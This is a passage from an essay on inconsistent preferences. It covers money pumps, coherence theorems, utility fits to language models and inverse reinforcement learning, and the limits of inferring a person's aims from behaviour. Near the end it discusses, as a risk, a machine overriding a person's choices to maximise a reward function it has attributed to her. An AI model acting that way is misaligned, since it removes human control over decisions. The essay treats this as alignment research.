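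This assumes that each preference is strong enough to be worth the fee, and that in each pair she always picks the option she picks most often. If she instead chose at her usual rates regardless of the fee, and each choice was independent, she would complete the cycle about 34% of the time (0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8).

Foresight protects her from this version. If she knows which offers are coming, she can predict that she will accept the last one, so trading C for B would leave her with A and a loss of $300. She prefers to keep C, so she stops there, having paid $100 for a grant she likes better than A.

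Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, designed a pump that works even on people who plan ahead. In a version that Gustafsson gives in his book, the broker makes up to three offers, and accepting any of them ends the series. Applied to the funder, it goes like this:

1. She can pay $100 and keep A.
2. If she refuses, she can switch to B for free.
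3. If she refuses again, she can switch to C for free.

She works backwards from the third offer, where she would take C because she prefers it to A. Refusing the second offer therefore means getting C, and she prefers B to C, so she would take B. This means that refusing the first offer leads to B. She prefers A to B, even after paying $100, so she pays. But she could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

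An earlier pump for people with foresight worked only if they trusted themselves to choose rationally even after an irrational choice. This one does not need that trust, because working backwards always leads the funder to accept an offer, and accepting ends the series.

Paying the $100 is the sensible choice for her, given what she would do later, so Gustafsson criticises the set of preferences that makes it sensible rather than the payment. He also thinks it does not matter whether she will ever meet such a broker, because her rationality should not depend on luck.

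*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions whether the set-up is realistic. The funder could decide at the start to refuse every offer, remember the decision and stick to it. Gustafsson's argument rules this out by assuming that what is rational at any point depends only on the options still open. When the third offer comes, she prefers C to A, and on this assumption her earlier plan gives her no reason to refuse. Someone who thinks past decisions can give reasons will reject the assumption. Even then, the funder can escape only by choosing A over C, against one of the three preferences in her cycle.

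### Are there coherence theorems?

Writers on AI safety have often made the stronger claim that "coherence theorems" prove an agent must either maximise expected utility or be liable to follow a dominated strategy. A strategy is dominated if some available alternative is better in a respect the agent cares about and worse in none. *There are no coherence theorems* (Thornley, 2023) finds that none of the theorems cited for this claim proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem and a similar one by Leonard Savage show that an agent whose preferences satisfy certain axioms can be represented as maximising expected utility, but neither concerns dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments, which are about sets of bets that guarantee a loss, constrain an agent's degrees of belief but not its preferences. The complete class theorem does concern dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences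 are complete and transitive.

Money-pump arguments support the axioms, but their conclusions are not theorems because they rely on assumptions that a critic can reject. Thornley's main target is the argument for Completeness. Suppose the funder has no preference between A and B, and still has none if A comes with a $100 fee. She might swap A for B and then pay $100 to swap back without ever going against a preference, even though she could have kept A for free. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option you like less than one you have already turned down. Under this policy, once she had given up A, she would refuse to pay $100 to get it back. Refusing goes against none of her preferences, because she does not prefer A with the fee to B.

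Thornley shows that an agent can always follow this policy without going against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive and it can foresee its choices. Such an agent is safe from money pumps for Completeness, although no utility function can represent it. Gustafsson recognises that the agent in this pump is never forced to accept both trades. He argues that if the whole sequence is irrational, at least one of its choices must be too. That may be true, but an agent who follows Thornley's policy never completes the sequence.

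The policy doesn't help with cycles, however. If the funder follows it when the broker makes his three offers, she refuses to pay $100 for A. She must then refuse B, which she likes less than paying $100 for A, and C, which she likes less than B. She keeps A for free, but only by going against her preference for C over A. So Thornley's objection is a good defence of someone whose preferences have gaps, but a weak defence of the funder.

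*Let's look for coherence theorems* states the missing theorem precisely and offers a proof that it is false in general.

### Does an inconsistent agent have reason to change?

Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, has questioned whether the funder has reason, by her own standards, to change her preferences even if she can lose money. The funder prefers A with her $300 to A without it, so she seems to have lost something. But she paid the money for three changes, each of which she judged worth more than its price. It is not obvious why she should change her preferences because of the one comparison rather than accept the loss because of the other three.

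Grace also points out that a small inconsistency can spread. Suppose someone is indifferent between an apple and $1, and between an apple and $2. By swapping dollars for apples and back, they can move from $1 to $2, or from $2 to $1, without making a trade they mind. If all their other preferences are connected to these, they are in effect indifferent between everything. They can then say equally well that it would be better to become more coherent or less coherent. Grace's doubt is tentative. She acknowledges that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to regard themselves as indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more coherent over time.

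Her doubt is hard to answer if all the funder's preferences have equal authority. But most people would trust some comparisons more than others. A with $300 and A without it differ in only one way, whereas comparing two charities means weighing several merits against each other. If the funder trusts the simple comparison more, she has a reason of her own to reconsider the cycle. Many people seem to want to correct cycles, although experimental results differ on how common this is. The money pump doesn't show which preferences the funder should trust, or which of the three she should give up.

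An agent might also become more coherent without having any reason to. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues against Shah that coherence arguments do bear on how advanced AI will behave. Training is one possible source of such a force. If developers reward a machine for what it has achieved by the end of a task, training will tend to remove any habit of wasting resources by going in circles. This is a good reason to expect fewer cycles in machines trained that way, but it depends on the training and does not follow from the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem.

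### Do language models have utility functions?

Language models are useful for testing what a good fit establishes, because researchers can ask them many more questions than a person. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, studied 23 models using 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot". They showed a model two outcomes at a time and asked which it would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped and combined the answers into percentages.

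They then fitted a utility function with random variation to each model's answers. Each outcome *x* has an average utility μ(*x*) and a variance σ²(*x*), and the probability of choosing *x* over *y* is

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μ(*x*) − μ(*y*)) / √(σ²(*x*) + σ²(*y*))),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The formula implies that a model chooses *x* more than half the time exactly when *x* has the higher average utility. Unlike a utility function over histories, this one can fail to fit, as it would for the funder's cycle.

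The fit improved as models became larger. In the largest models, the answers about three randomly chosen outcomes had a less than 1% probability of forming a cycle. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would produce a cycle 25% of the time, and the funder would do so 36% of the time if her answers were independent (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 for her usual cycle, plus 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.4 for its reverse). Larger models also came closer to valuing a lottery at the average utility of its prizes. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that value systems have emerged in these models "in a meaningful sense".

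The results are strong evidence that the larger models' answers are not random, but the test is easier to pass than it looks, because three outcomes picked at random from a varied list will often be easy to rank. Tversky found cycles by using gambles that differed only slightly, and a low rate of cycles across random triples does not show how a model would do on choices that close. Combining the two orders can also hide an inconsistency. A model that always answers "A", whichever outcome comes first, ends up at 50% and looks indifferent, when in a person we would call the same pattern a framing effect.

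It is also unclear how far the utilities explain what the models do. To test this, Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, such as which painting from a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility just over 60% of the time. The utilities therefore partly predict answers in another format, but naming a painting is not the same as acting to save one. The researchers could also estimate the utilities from the models' internal activity, which shows that the information is present but not that the models use it to choose.

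Training data could also explain the consistency. Larger models' utilities were more alike, which Mazeika and colleagues suspect is due to overlapping training data. A model that had learned from that data how people typically rank outcomes could answer consistently without trying to bring any of those outcomes about.

A good fit at one time also doesn't guarantee consistency over time. When GPT-4o chose between $1,000 now and other sums later, its answers closely followed a hyperbolic curve, in which the value of a payment falls quickly over the first months of delay and more slowly after that. An agent that reapplies such a curve each month can reverse its plans as a payment gets closer, as the funder did when choosing between a November and a December payment.

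Mazeika and colleagues do not think a model's utilities should be followed just because they fit its choices. By their calculation, GPT-4o would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and they propose retraining models to have the values of a citizens' assembly instead. They also note that GPT-4o may deny valuing one country's people above another's if asked directly. If so, its stated principle contradicts its pairwise choices, much as Ravi's view of taxes in general contradicts his view of income tax. The utility function cannot represent this conflict because it is fitted only to the choices.

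## Can an inconsistent agent's objectives be inferred from its behaviour?

A utility function fitted to the funder's choices also reproduces her mistakes. A machine meant to help her, rather than just predict her choices, has to work out what she was aiming at even when she chose badly.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a programmer writes a reward function and a machine learns by trial and error to maximise it. This works for chess, where a win can be worth 1 and a loss −1, but it is hard to write a reward function for cleaning a table. In inverse reinforcement learning, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, the machine instead watches someone clean tables and looks for a reward function that would explain what they do. Economists had separately developed a similar method, and Rawat and Rust survey both in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse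 Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate what travellers want from a route, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

Copying people's behaviour would be simpler than inferring their objectives, but a machine that copies people does no better than they do, and may be useless in situations they never faced. A machine with a reward function can search for the best action in a new situation, and may find a better one than a person would.

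To infer rewards from behaviour, a machine needs an assumption about how people turn their aims into actions. Early methods assumed that people act optimally. Many later ones assume Boltzmann rationality, which allows for random mistakes. Even if people do act optimally, some ambiguity remains. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change which behaviour is best. This ambiguity is harmless, and observing the person in enough different environments can remove any other ambiguity.

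The assumption of random slips fails when someone keeps making the same mistake. For example, the funder plans each January to give $110,000 in December, but usually gives $100,000 in November instead. Suppose she does this in nine years out of ten, and a machine sees only her November choices. Under Boltzmann rationality, the option she picks more often must be the one she values more, so the machine will infer that she prefers the smaller, earlier payment. If the November choice is a lapse, this inference is wrong, and more data of the same kind will make the machine more confident in it.

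### Every reward function fits every pattern of behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, asked what a machine could infer if it assumed nothing about how rational a person is. They describe the person as a pair made up of a reward function R, which takes values between −1 and 1, and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy. A policy specifies what the person does in every situation. The planner therefore contains all her skill and biases. A pair is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π, where π is her actual policy.

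They also assume that the machine knows her policy perfectly and can predict everything she will do. This makes the result stronger, because more data would not help the machine work out what it still doesn't know.

"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) proves that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps that reward function to that policy. The proof is short, because a planner can ignore the reward function and produce the policy regardless. Behaviour alone therefore does not rule out any reward function.

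For example, the funder approves the surgical programme after a survival report but rejects it after a death report. There are two situations and two actions, and each of the six pairs in this table produces exactly her policy.

| Planner | Reward function |
|---|---|
| Ignores the reward; approves after a survival report and rejects after a death report | 0 for everything |
| Picks the action with the highest reward | 1 for approving after a survival report or rejecting after a death report, 0 otherwise |
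| Picks the action with the lowest reward | −1 for approving after a survival report or rejecting after a death report, 0 otherwise |
| Picks the action with the highest reward, but always rejects after a death report | 1 for approving, 0 for rejecting |
| Picks the action with the highest reward, but always approves after a survival report | 1 for rejecting, 0 for approving |
| Picks the action with the lowest reward, but always rejects after a death report | −1 for approving, 0 for rejecting |

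The top three rows are what Armstrong and Mindermann call degenerate pairs. The funder either wants nothing, wants to do exactly what she does, or wants the opposite and fails every time. The next two rows are more sensible. Either she wants to fund the programme and the mention of deaths puts her off, or she doesn't want to and the mention of survival persuades her. The last row reverses the first of these two. She wants to keep money from the programme, but is so bad at getting what she wants that she funds it unless the wording stops her.

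A machine that acted on the wrong row could do a lot of harm. Armstrong and Mindermann measure this by regret, the gap between the best total reward the machine could have achieved and the reward it can expect from the policy it follows:

Reg(π, R) = V\*(R) − V(π, R).

Using an earlier result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they show that whatever policy the machine follows, for some reward function its regret is at least half the largest regret possible:

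max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ · max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

Suppose the machine makes one decision after each kind of report. The largest possible regret is 4, because in each of the two situations it could take an action worth −1 when the other was worth 1. If it follows a fixed rule, there is a reward function for which both of its decisions are wrong, and its regret is 4. If it tosses a coin each time, its expected total is 0 and the best possible total is 2, so its expected regret is 2. This is half the maximum, so no method beats tossing a coin in the worst case.

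This bound applies only to the worst case. A machine could do much better if it had good reason to think some reward functions more likely than others, but observing behaviour does not provide that reason. Armstrong and Mindermann compare this to David Hume's point that we cannot derive what ought to be from what is without a further assumption.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists face a similar problem, since many theories fit any set of data. They usually prefer the simpler ones, and Armstrong and Mindermann considered whether the machine could do the same. They measured the complexity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it.

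Applying the planner to the reward function produces the policy, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a little extra code to become a program for the policy. The program for the pair therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the policy. To build the degenerate pair in which the funder wants to do exactly what she does, a programmer can take her policy, give a reward of 1 for following it, and add a planner that picks the highest reward. These additions are short, so the degenerate pairs are always within a few lines of code of the simplest compatible pair.

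A sensible pair probably has to contain more, because it must specify which of the funder's responses are errors and how large each error is. Describing even a familiar bias takes a lot of detail. For instance, people will pay more for goods after thinking about a high but irrelevant number, and this effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about what counts as an error. When Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky studied Allais's problem in 1974, participants gave different answers about which choices were rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that a sensible pair contains a lot of information that the policy doesn't. They prove that the degenerate pairs are about as simple as any, but this claim about sensible pairs is a conjecture.

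Changing the measure of complexity does not seem to help. If we also count how long a program takes to run, the pair in which the funder wants nothing is still about as simple as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex excludes all three degenerate pairs, but we can build new ones that split the complexity between planner and reward.

The opposite reward is a problem even if the conjecture is false. For any planner p, let −p be the planner that treats each reward function as p would treat its negative. If p with R produces the funder's policy, then so does −p with −R. Adding two minus signs hardly lengthens a program, so simplicity does little to distinguish a plausible account of what she wants from its exact opposite.

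Opposite aims can also produce the same action in ordinary life. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a hand that loses only if he holds one particular pair of cards. He is unlikely to hold that pair, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls his bet. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to him and want him to win, and have judged from his confidence that he will.

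The significance of a small difference in length depends on the programming language. Under the usual conversion from length to probability, each extra bit halves the probability, so if the minus signs add ten bits, the reversed pair is about a thousand times less likely. But the reversed pair could be the shorter one in another language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their theorem is false in some languages, such as one in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct pair, though we could design that language only if we already knew the correct pair. They therefore restrict the theorem to "reasonable" languages, in which simple operations such as negation have short programs, but there is no agreed account of what makes a language reasonable.

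The theorem also assumes that the machine observes only behaviour. Someone who could also observe Alice's brain might find that she was calculating odds from the cards, which would suggest she wants the money. But they would first have to know which processes in her brain represent the cards and which represent Bob.

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, describes a similar difficulty, the "easy goal inference problem". The problem is to find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. Christiano considers even this problem wide open. A more accurate model of her behaviour doesn't solve it, since a perfect model would only let a machine imitate her. To do better than she does, the machine needs a model of which parts of her behaviour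 are mistakes. He thinks simple models of error are good enough in narrow domains such as driving, which may be why inferring goals from behaviour works for Google Maps, but they are probably not good enough for designing a city or running a company.

### Adding assumptions about mistakes

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the machine needs assumptions about what counts as an error or a true aim, and that it cannot get these normative assumptions from observation. People must already share some of them, because they often agree about when someone is being irrational.

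If the machine asks the funder what she wants, her answers are just more behaviour to explain, because her policy already includes what she would say. They are evidence of what she wants only if the machine assumes that some of them are true. The online essay *Normative assumptions* discusses the assumption that expressed regret is accurate. Under this assumption, if the funder says in December that she should have waited, the machine can treat her November payment as a lapse. The assumption is useful but can be wrong, because people sometimes lie or misjudge themselves. Training the machine on statements that people have labelled true or misleading has the same problem, since the labels are human statements too.

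*Normative assumptions* also considers why people agree that certain influences are biases. If a buyer offers more for a product after hearing a high random number, nearly everyone calls this a bias. If she offers more after the seller compliments her than after the seller insults her, this looks less like a bias, and it may seem perfectly rational if the exchange is being broadcast to the world. In all three cases, her offer depends on something other than the product. To call only one of them a bias, we need a view about what should matter to her, or which reasons are good. Broome's rule for redescribing options required a similar judgment. A reader's comment on the essay makes the same point about money pumps. If the funder enjoyed trading in a circle, the $300 she lost would be the price of the entertainment.

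Another approach is to build particular biases into the model of how the agent plans. Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman did this in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) and a related paper. They used Bayesian inference to estimate people's preferences together with biases such as short-sighted planning and hyperbolic discounting.

The funder's reversal shows why this can help. Suppose she divides the value of a payment by 1 + 0.2*t*, where *t* is the delay in months. In January, the November payment is worth $33,333 to her (100,000/3) and the December payment $34,375 (110,000/3.2), so she plans to wait. In November, the immediate payment is worth $100,000 and the December payment $91,667 (110,000/1.2), so she takes the immediate payment. A single aim and one discounting parameter (0.2) therefore explain both choices.

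A machine that assumed exponential discounting, with a constant rate of, say, 1% a month, could not explain both her January judgment and her November choice. Let *n* be the reward she gets from the November payment and *d* the reward from the December one. Her January judgment implies that *n* < 0.99*d*, and her November choice implies that *n* > 0.99*d*. The machine would have to treat one of these as a random error, however often she repeated it. Any other constant rate leads to the same contradiction.

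But the better fit doesn't show that the November choice is a mistake. She may care about giving as soon as she has the chance, and think her January plan was the mistake because it ignored this. Researchers who call the hyperbolic curve a bias are making a normative assumption.

Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the biases from data instead of choosing them in advance. In *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019), they replaced the fixed planner with one the machine could adjust during training. This sometimes recovered the reward better than assuming the wrong bias did. But an adjustable planner is only approximate, and the loss from this was much larger than the gain from learning the bias. They concluded that, for the foreseeable future, machines would need to combine data with existing knowledge of human biases.

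A person's irrationality can help a machine infer what she wants, if the machine models that irrationality correctly. In an example from *Human irrationality* (2021), by Chan, Critch and Dragan, a person can move towards either of two rewards but risks falling into a hole. A rational person moves away from the hole whichever reward is larger, so the machine can't tell from her move which one she prefers. An over-optimistic person takes the risk and heads for the larger reward. The machine can learn more from her move than from the rational person's if it models her as over-optimistic, but if it wrongly models her as rational, it may conclude that she doesn't mind the hole.

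### Short-sighted planners, learners and hidden biases

Recent methods use more realistic models of how people plan. Standard inverse reinforcement learning assumes that people consider all the future consequences of their actions. Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with State-Dependent Foresight for Human Decision-Making*, assume instead that people look only a limited number of steps ahead, and that the number varies with the situation. They tested their method on 52 people crossing a simulated road and 47 people overtaking on a simulated highway. It correctly predicted 65% of actions in the crossing task and 72% in the highway task, compared with 55% and 63% for a standard method. Measures based on the estimated foresight also correlated with participants' self-reported anxiety and impulsivity, which is some evidence that the estimates reflect real traits.

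But better predictions do not show that the method has found the right reward. The rewards it inferred were consistent with those from the standard method, so the main improvement seems to be in describing how people plan. Both tasks had a scoring system, which gave participants a clear common aim. Kim and colleagues note that inferring a reward requires an assumption about how the person plans, citing Armstrong and Mindermann and later work by Skalse and Abate.

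In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) took the reward as given, rather than inferring it, and estimated which objects simulated drivers tended to overlook, using 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers. They could readily detect a tendency to ignore traffic cones, where the penalty for a collision was 10 points. A tendency to ignore parked cars was harder to detect, although hitting one carried a 100-point penalty and ended the drive. The drivers attend to objects that matter for their plans, so they usually notice a parked car despite the bias. The biases with the worst potential consequences may therefore be among the hardest to find in ordinary behaviour.

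Some apparent inconsistency comes from learning. Someone who is still finding out which films she likes will choose some that she later avoids. In *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) asked what an observer could infer about such a person if she has a fixed reward function but has to discover it by experience. An observer who assumes only that her average shortfall from the best option shrinks towards zero can learn which option is best, but has no reliable way to estimate the other rewards. Once she watches nothing but thrillers, for example, her choices no longer show whether she likes comedies more than westerns.

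The observer can infer more about the agent's rewards if the agent settles into Boltzmann rationality, because she will keep choosing worse options at rates that reflect their value to her. If she chooses thrillers four times as often as comedies, her reward for thrillers is higher by (ln 4)/β, where β is her reliability in the Boltzmann model. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, given β and a fixed total for the rewards, an observer can estimate the rewards from such frequencies with an average error that shrinks over time. As in the example with the hole, an observer can learn more from imperfect choices than from perfect ones, provided that the observer knows how they are imperfect.

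An observer may not know whether a person is biased at all. *From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies whether the observer could find out from the person's actions. Suppose a funder repeatedly chooses one of several charities to run a pilot project and then sees whether the pilot succeeds. A machine observing her sees only which charity she chooses. She recognises every success but mistakes a fifth of failures for successes. If a charity's pilots succeed half the time, they will seem to her to succeed 60% of the time (0.5 + 0.2 × 0.5).

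Her choices will follow exactly the same pattern as those of an unbiased funder whose pilots really succeed 60% of the time, if both start with the same beliefs and choose in the same way. Biechy and colleagues prove that this holds for any fixed rates of misperception, so the machine can only guess which funder it is observing, however long it watches. The proof assumes that the machine doesn't know how the pilots turned out. If it had independent records of the results, it might be able to tell the two funders apart.

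The machine can detect some biases by intervening. With confirmation bias, the more confident the funder is in a charity, the less likely she is to register a failure. Suppose the machine makes one charity's pilots fail many times in a row. An unbiased funder will eventually give up on the charity, but a biased one who was confident enough at the start will probably stick with it, so her next choice is good evidence of whether she is biased. The same test can't detect a fixed tendency to overlook successes, because someone with that tendency registers failures just as an unbiased person does. Biechy and colleagues leave open whether a machine could detect confirmation bias without intervening. Here, intervening would mean sabotaging the pilots, which the funder might reasonably refuse to allow. The test also wouldn't show what she values, only whether she misperceives results.

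Even if an agent has no biases and an observer knows what it is trying to maximise, the observer may still not know what it believes. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) gives the example of an AI system that chooses between two treatments and knows their effects on its current patients. Some new patients also take a drug that changes their blood pressure. Two models of the disease fit everything the system has done so far, but one favours the first treatment for the new patients and the other favours the second. On a scale from −1 to 1, the system's past behaviour only narrows its estimate of the second treatment's advantage over the first to between −0.4 and 0.8, so it could choose either.

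### One aim pursued badly, or no single aim?

Nearly all these methods assume that a person has a single reward function that she pursues imperfectly. For example, the learners in Abdel Sadek and colleagues' model eventually discover theirs. If the funder has no such function, these methods will still return one, because for any reward function and any policy, some planner connects the two. Inferring a reward function is therefore no evidence that she had a single aim. Christiano suspects that progress in cognitive science may show that the question of what a person really wants is not well defined. *Normative assumptions* goes further and describes people's values as "inconsistent and underdefined", adding that different people and cultures would resolve the inconsistencies very differently.

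The funder's choices among A, B and C could be a case of either kind. Suppose she only wants to save as many lives as possible, so she would rank the grants A, B, C, but C's attractive brochure distracts her whenever she compares C with A. Removing the brochures should then end the cycle, and she would probably be glad to have the mistake pointed out. Suppose instead that she cares about both cost and how much she trusts the directors, and has never decided how to weigh them against each other. Removing the brochures would make no difference in that case, and she might see the cycle and still not know which preference to give up.

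Experiments could therefore help distinguish a systematic error from an unresolved conflict, even though her past choices fit both. They would still rely on the normative assumption that she does not value good brochures for their own sake, but this assumption is modest, and researchers could ask the funder to confirm it. Both explanations could also be partly true. If removing the brochures made her choose C over A less often but did not end the cycle, a model with one aim and one bias would explain only part of her behaviour.

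A machine that mistakes a conflict between a person's values for an error could override something she values. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that if a person is not fully rational, a machine that maximises the reward function it attributes to her can gain by overriding her choices, because those choices do not maximise that function. If the funder's only aim is to save lives, overriding her choice of C would at least serve that aim, though she might object to losing control. But if she also cares about trusting the directors, and the machine has classified this as a bias, it would be overriding one of her values.

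## Can assumptions about good reasons settle what the agent wants?

A machine that infers the funder's aims has to assume something about which of her choices are mistakes. Philosophers of mind have a general proposal about what to assume, called interpretationism. It holds that a person's beliefs and desires are those assigned to her by the interpretation that makes most sense of her. If this is right, assumptions about good reasoning are part of what it means to want something, and not just a convenience for the observer.

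*Knowledge and Content* (Siantonas, 2023) explains that we usually know what our neighbours mean and want. If we can work this out correctly, the principles we use must have some connection with what makes the answer correct. We also have to interpret a person's attitudes together, because different combinations of desires and beliefs could lead to the same action.

### From charity to good reasons

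The philosopher Donald Davidson proposed a principle of charity, by which we interpret a speaker whose language we don't know by assigning meanings to her words that make as many as possible of the sentences she accepts true. But sensible people can have false beliefs. If every newspaper has told the funder that a badly run charity is well run, we should expect her to believe it. Siantonas concludes from the history of the principle that we make the best sense of people by interpreting them as believing well, which is not always the same as believing truly.

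In *Radical Interpretation* (1974), David Lewis imagined knowing every physical fact about a man called Karl and having to work out what he believes and wants. Lewis suggested two main constraints. Karl's beliefs and desires should give him good reasons for what he does, and they should be roughly the ones he ought to have, given the life he has led. Elliott's *Radical Misinterpretation* (2023) explains that Lewis later divided the constraints differently. Principles of fit concern a mental state's causes and effects. For example, a state is an intention to raise one's hand only if it typically makes the hand go up. Principles of humanity limit what people can believe and want. Lewis thought a basic craving for a saucer of mud, for example, would be unintelligible.

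In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Robert Williams gave good reasons a larger role. On his account, the correct interpretation is the one that makes a person's actions most substantively rational given her experiences, so an interpretation can make her attitudes fit together and still be incorrect.

### A bizarre reading that fits

Suppose the funder gives to a malaria charity after reading a report that its nets save lives, and would have given elsewhere if the report had been worse. The obvious reading is that she wants to save lives. We could also say that all she wants is saucers of mud, and that she is certain one appears on a distant planet whenever a charity saves a life. On this reading, she would make exactly the same choices, whatever she learned about the charities. She might even say she wants to save lives, because she expects this to encourage other donors and produce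 more mud.

The attitudes in this reading fit together perfectly, so structural rationality can't exclude it, but Williams's standard can. Nothing in the funder's experience supports her supposed belief about the planet, and she has no reason to want mud there. She responds to reasons much better on the obvious reading.

The same standard rules out several interpretations that fit her decisions about the surgical programme. If she wanted to do exactly what she does, she would care about wording she has no reason to care about. If she wanted the opposite, she would fail to do what she wants every time, which is about as irrational as a person can be.

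Two sensible readings remain, one on which she wants to fund the programme and one on which she doesn't. Each attributes one mistake to her, in her response to one of the reports. Williams's standard seems to favour whichever aim she has better reason to have, so it favours the first reading if the programme is worth its cost. This may be a sensible guide for a trustee, but it is a doubtful way to find out what she wants, because she might have the worse aim.

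It is also unclear whose view of good reasons to use. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson, in *Radical Interpretation and Decision Theory*, note that three people with different desires, beliefs and evidence would each give a different charitable interpretation of the same person. A defender of Williams can reply that the correct interpretation depends on what the reasons really are, not on what an interpreter thinks they are. That answers the philosophical worry, but anyone building a machine would still have to rely on somebody's view of the reasons.

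### Can decision theory do the interpreting?

Decision theory seems to offer a way to interpret people that relies on fewer judgments about what is good. Davidson and Lewis were impressed by a theorem that Ethan Bolker proved for Richard Jeffrey's version of the theory. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, we can derive probabilities and utilities from them and take these to be her degrees of belief and desire.

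Hattiangadi and Stefánsson argue that no existing theorem of this kind can do what an interpreter needs. Their argument has four premises:

1. There is a fact about what an agent, whom they call Karla, believes and wants.
2. A successful interpreter could work out this fact from the physical facts and the principles of interpretation, without any prior information about Karla's mind.
3. The interpreter has to start with decision theory. To use charity, the interpreter would already have to know what evidence Karla takes herself to have and what she believed before she got it.
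4. Every existing theorem either leaves conflicting interpretations open, or doesn't apply to real people, or needs information that the physical facts don't provide.

If all four premises are true, interpretation based on existing decision theory fails. They argue mainly for the fourth premise, by examining the main theorems in turn.

Jeffrey's theory has the first problem. In his theory, people rank pieces of news by how good they would expect things to be if the news were true. Suppose the funder is thinking about how a grant might turn out. Here are two interpretations of her.

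| Result of the grant | Probability (first reading) | Utility (first reading) | Probability (second reading) | Utility (second reading) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goes well | 30% | 1 | 45% | 2/3 |
| Changes nothing | 40% | 0 | 40% | 0 |
| Does harm | 30% | −1 | 15% | −2 |

For each result, probability times utility is the same on both readings, and so is her ranking of every piece of news about the result. For example, the news that the grant will either go well or change nothing has an expected utility of about 0.43 on the first reading (0.3/0.7) and 0.35 on the second (0.3/0.85). On both readings, this news ranks above news that the grant will change nothing and below news that it will go well.

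But the readings differ on what she believes. On the first, she thinks the grant is more likely to change nothing than to go well, and on the second she thinks the opposite. They also differ on how she feels about risk. On the second, harm is three times as bad for her as success is good, which a trustee would want to know. Jeffrey's theory could be used to identify one correct reading if her preferences had no upper limit, so that she could always think of something better, but Hattiangadi and Stefánsson doubt that people are like this.

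The second problem arises because Leonard Savage's theory yields a single set of probabilities by requiring more of the agent. She must have preferences about acts that produce the same consequence whatever happens. Even in a weaker version of the theory, one of these acts might have to produce the same consequence whether a meteorite soon kills everyone or humanity survives for another 200,000 years. Nobody could perform that act, and a sensible person may have no opinion about it.

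The second problem is especially serious for inconsistent agents. The funder's cycle violates Transitivity, an axiom of these theories. If having beliefs and desires required satisfying the axioms, she would have none, which is absurd. Hattiangadi and Stefánsson make the general point that an account of this kind must allow for ordinary people "with all of their foibles and imperfections".

The third problem arises when theorists add information to Jeffrey's theory. James Joyce added facts about which of two propositions a person thinks more likely, but these are among the things the interpreter is trying to discover. Richard Bradley added preferences about conditionals. For example, someone might prefer learning that there will be white wine if dinner is chicken to learning that there will be beer if dinner is beef. We can offer her chicken with wine or beef with beer, but Hattiangadi and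 Stefánsson argue that no choice we could offer would reveal her preference between the two conditionals.

They think the difficulty is structural. Axioms weak enough for everyone to satisfy do not settle what an agent wants, and stronger ones exclude ordinary people or require knowledge of their minds. They do not claim to have shown that every possible decision theory must fail.

### Elliott's defence of Lewis

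Elliott replies that the third premise misrepresents Lewis, who never thought that preferences alone determine what someone believes and wants. Evidence and the limits on what it makes sense to want also matter. Suppose the funder has read that similar grants did harm in 15% of cases. That evidence would favour the second reading in the table, although both readings fit her preferences.

Elliott also distinguishes a decision theory from the theorems about it. A person's preferences are consistent with Jeffrey's theory if at least one coherent set of probabilities and utilities would produce them. The theorems' axioms are stronger than this condition, and an interpreter has no reason to insist on them.

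Lewis also allowed people to depart somewhat from the theory. He thought our everyday understanding of each other assumes only that people are close enough to rational, and he warned against interpretations that make them too rational. On this view, the funder can have cyclic preferences and still have beliefs and desires, as long as she makes sense in most other ways.

Elliott emphasises two other parts of Lewis's account that give an interpreter more information. One is how a person would have behaved if her evidence had been different. The circus has never come to town, so Karl has never run away from a clown, but he may still be afraid of them. The other is what happens in other people, since Lewis identified beliefs and desires with inner states that typically play a certain role in human beings. Karl might therefore want fame because he is in the state that typically makes people seek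 it, even if the best explanation of his own behaviour would not mention a desire for fame. Similarly, the funder might want to save lives even if something else usually determines her choices, and an observer who saw only her behaviour could miss this.

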